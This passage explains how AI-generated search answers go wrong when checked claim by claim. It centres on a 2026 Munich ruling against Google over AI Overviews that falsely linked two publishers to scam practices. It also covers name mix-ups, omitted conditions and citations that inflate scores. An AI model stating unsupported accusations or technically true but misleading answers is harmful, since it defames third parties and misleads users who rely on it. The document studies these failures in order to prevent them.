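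If a system can't establish that a source is right, it can attribute the claim to the source. "Some reviewers complain that the shop doesn't answer letters" is a claim about the reviews, which entail it, but dropping the attribution makes it a claim about the shop. That difference was part of a case against Google in 2026.

### Two firms in one answer

On 28 May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich I ruled against Google in a case that two related publishers had brought over AI Overviews. The judgment, LG München I (2026), concerns two overviews from January. Both appeared when someone searched for the publishers' online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested.

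One overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. Between them, the two overviews included accusations that the publishers lured customers into subscriptions, changed names to avoid being traced, and billed people for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that never took place. They also linked the publishers to other companies with a bad reputation.

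Both overviews cited a law firm's warning about one of those companies. The warning didn't mention the publishers, and none of the linked pages connected them with the other companies. The publishers supplied a sworn statement that no connection existed, and Google offered no specific evidence against it. Google pointed to customer reviews that complained about the publishers, but the court found that these concerned poor service and badly handled orders, not subscriptions people had taken out unknowingly. It added that the reviews couldn't prove the complaints were true, since review sites don't verify what people post.

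According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), the ruling is unusual because German courts normally hold a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The Munich court instead held Google directly liable because the overviews contained new statements with their own wording and structure. The court also noted that Google could have compared the overviews with the pages behind them but hadn't, even after the publishers complained.

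Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a statement is still a statement even if people can disprove it with further research, and that readers had no reason to doubt an overview that was complete in itself. It prohibited most of the accusations. Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026).

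A Berlin court took a different view four days later, rejecting trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results, according to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a comparison of the two cases by the law firm Grünecker. The court reasoned that users understand the summaries as information from other websites and that the operator only provides the technical means. The two decisions apply different areas of law, so they don't directly conflict, but they leave unsettled whose statement an AI summary is. Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and warns that broad liability could make providers restrict too much.

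Claim-by-claim checking should have caught the Munich error if the checker kept the publisher's name in each claim. An article about another company doesn't support "The publisher bills people for Premium Gold packages", so under the four tests the source is unrelated and the claim is unlinked. But if the extractor shortens the claim to "The company bills people for Premium Gold packages", the article supports it, and the checker approves a statement that is true of the other company in an answer about the publisher.

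The mistake is harder to catch when two people share a name. Suppose one page reports that Anna Berg is the harbor master and another reports that a court fined Anna Berg for smuggling, but they are different women. Each claim, including the name, appears to be entailed by its page. An answer that combines the claims falsely accuses the harbor master of smuggling.

Before combining pages, the system should also check that they concern the same person or firm. For a company, it can compare registration numbers, addresses and web domains. For a person, it can compare dates of birth, jobs and places. If nothing links the two pages, the answer should keep them separate or leave out the one that may concern someone else. Google's later overviews did something similar for the publishers and included an explicit warning not to confuse them with the dubious company.

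### Leaving out the condition that matters

Suppose a traveler asks, "I'm visiting on a Saturday in January. When is the last boat back?" The system answers, "In winter the last boat leaves at 17:30," and cites P1. The claim is true and passes every test, but P1 also lists the winter service as weekdays only, so there is no boat on Saturday.

Claim-by-claim checks start from the answer, so they can't detect what is missing from it. One remedy is for the checker to also list the conditions, exceptions and dates in each cited passage, then decide whether each one applies to the user's question and would change what the user does. "Weekdays only", for example, matters only to someone traveling on a weekend. A medical guideline can contain dozens of exceptions, so without this filter the answer would fill up with caveats.

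Another remedy is to write down what a reasonable reader would conclude from the whole answer and test that conclusion as a claim. Here the conclusion is "I can take a boat at 17:30 on Saturday", which P1 contradicts. The same check would flag the harbor master's supposed conviction, because no page supports the conclusion that she and the convicted woman are the same person. This check requires a model that predicts readers' conclusions well, and it can fault an answer unfairly, since readers can draw conclusions that the answer doesn't justify.

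The Munich court faced a version of this problem when the publishers asked it to prohibit the statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The court refused because neither overview contained those words, and readers could at most have formed that opinion themselves. Under German law, an implied statement is unlawful only if it is a factual claim that the text forces on the reader. That is a sensible limit on what a court may forbid, but a useful answer has to meet a higher standard. The ferry answer does not force the traveler to believe that a boat runs on Saturday, yet most people who had asked that question would go to the pier.

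Summary scores can be high even when the claim that answers the question has no citation. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, someone asks how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in the novel *The Choice*. The model answers "three months" without citing a source for it. It attaches five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", which only repeat or describe the title in the question. If the cited documents mention the novel, all five citations count as correct and precision is 100%. Checking whether the claim that answers the question has its own citation would catch this, and is much easier to automate than predicting what a reader will conclude.
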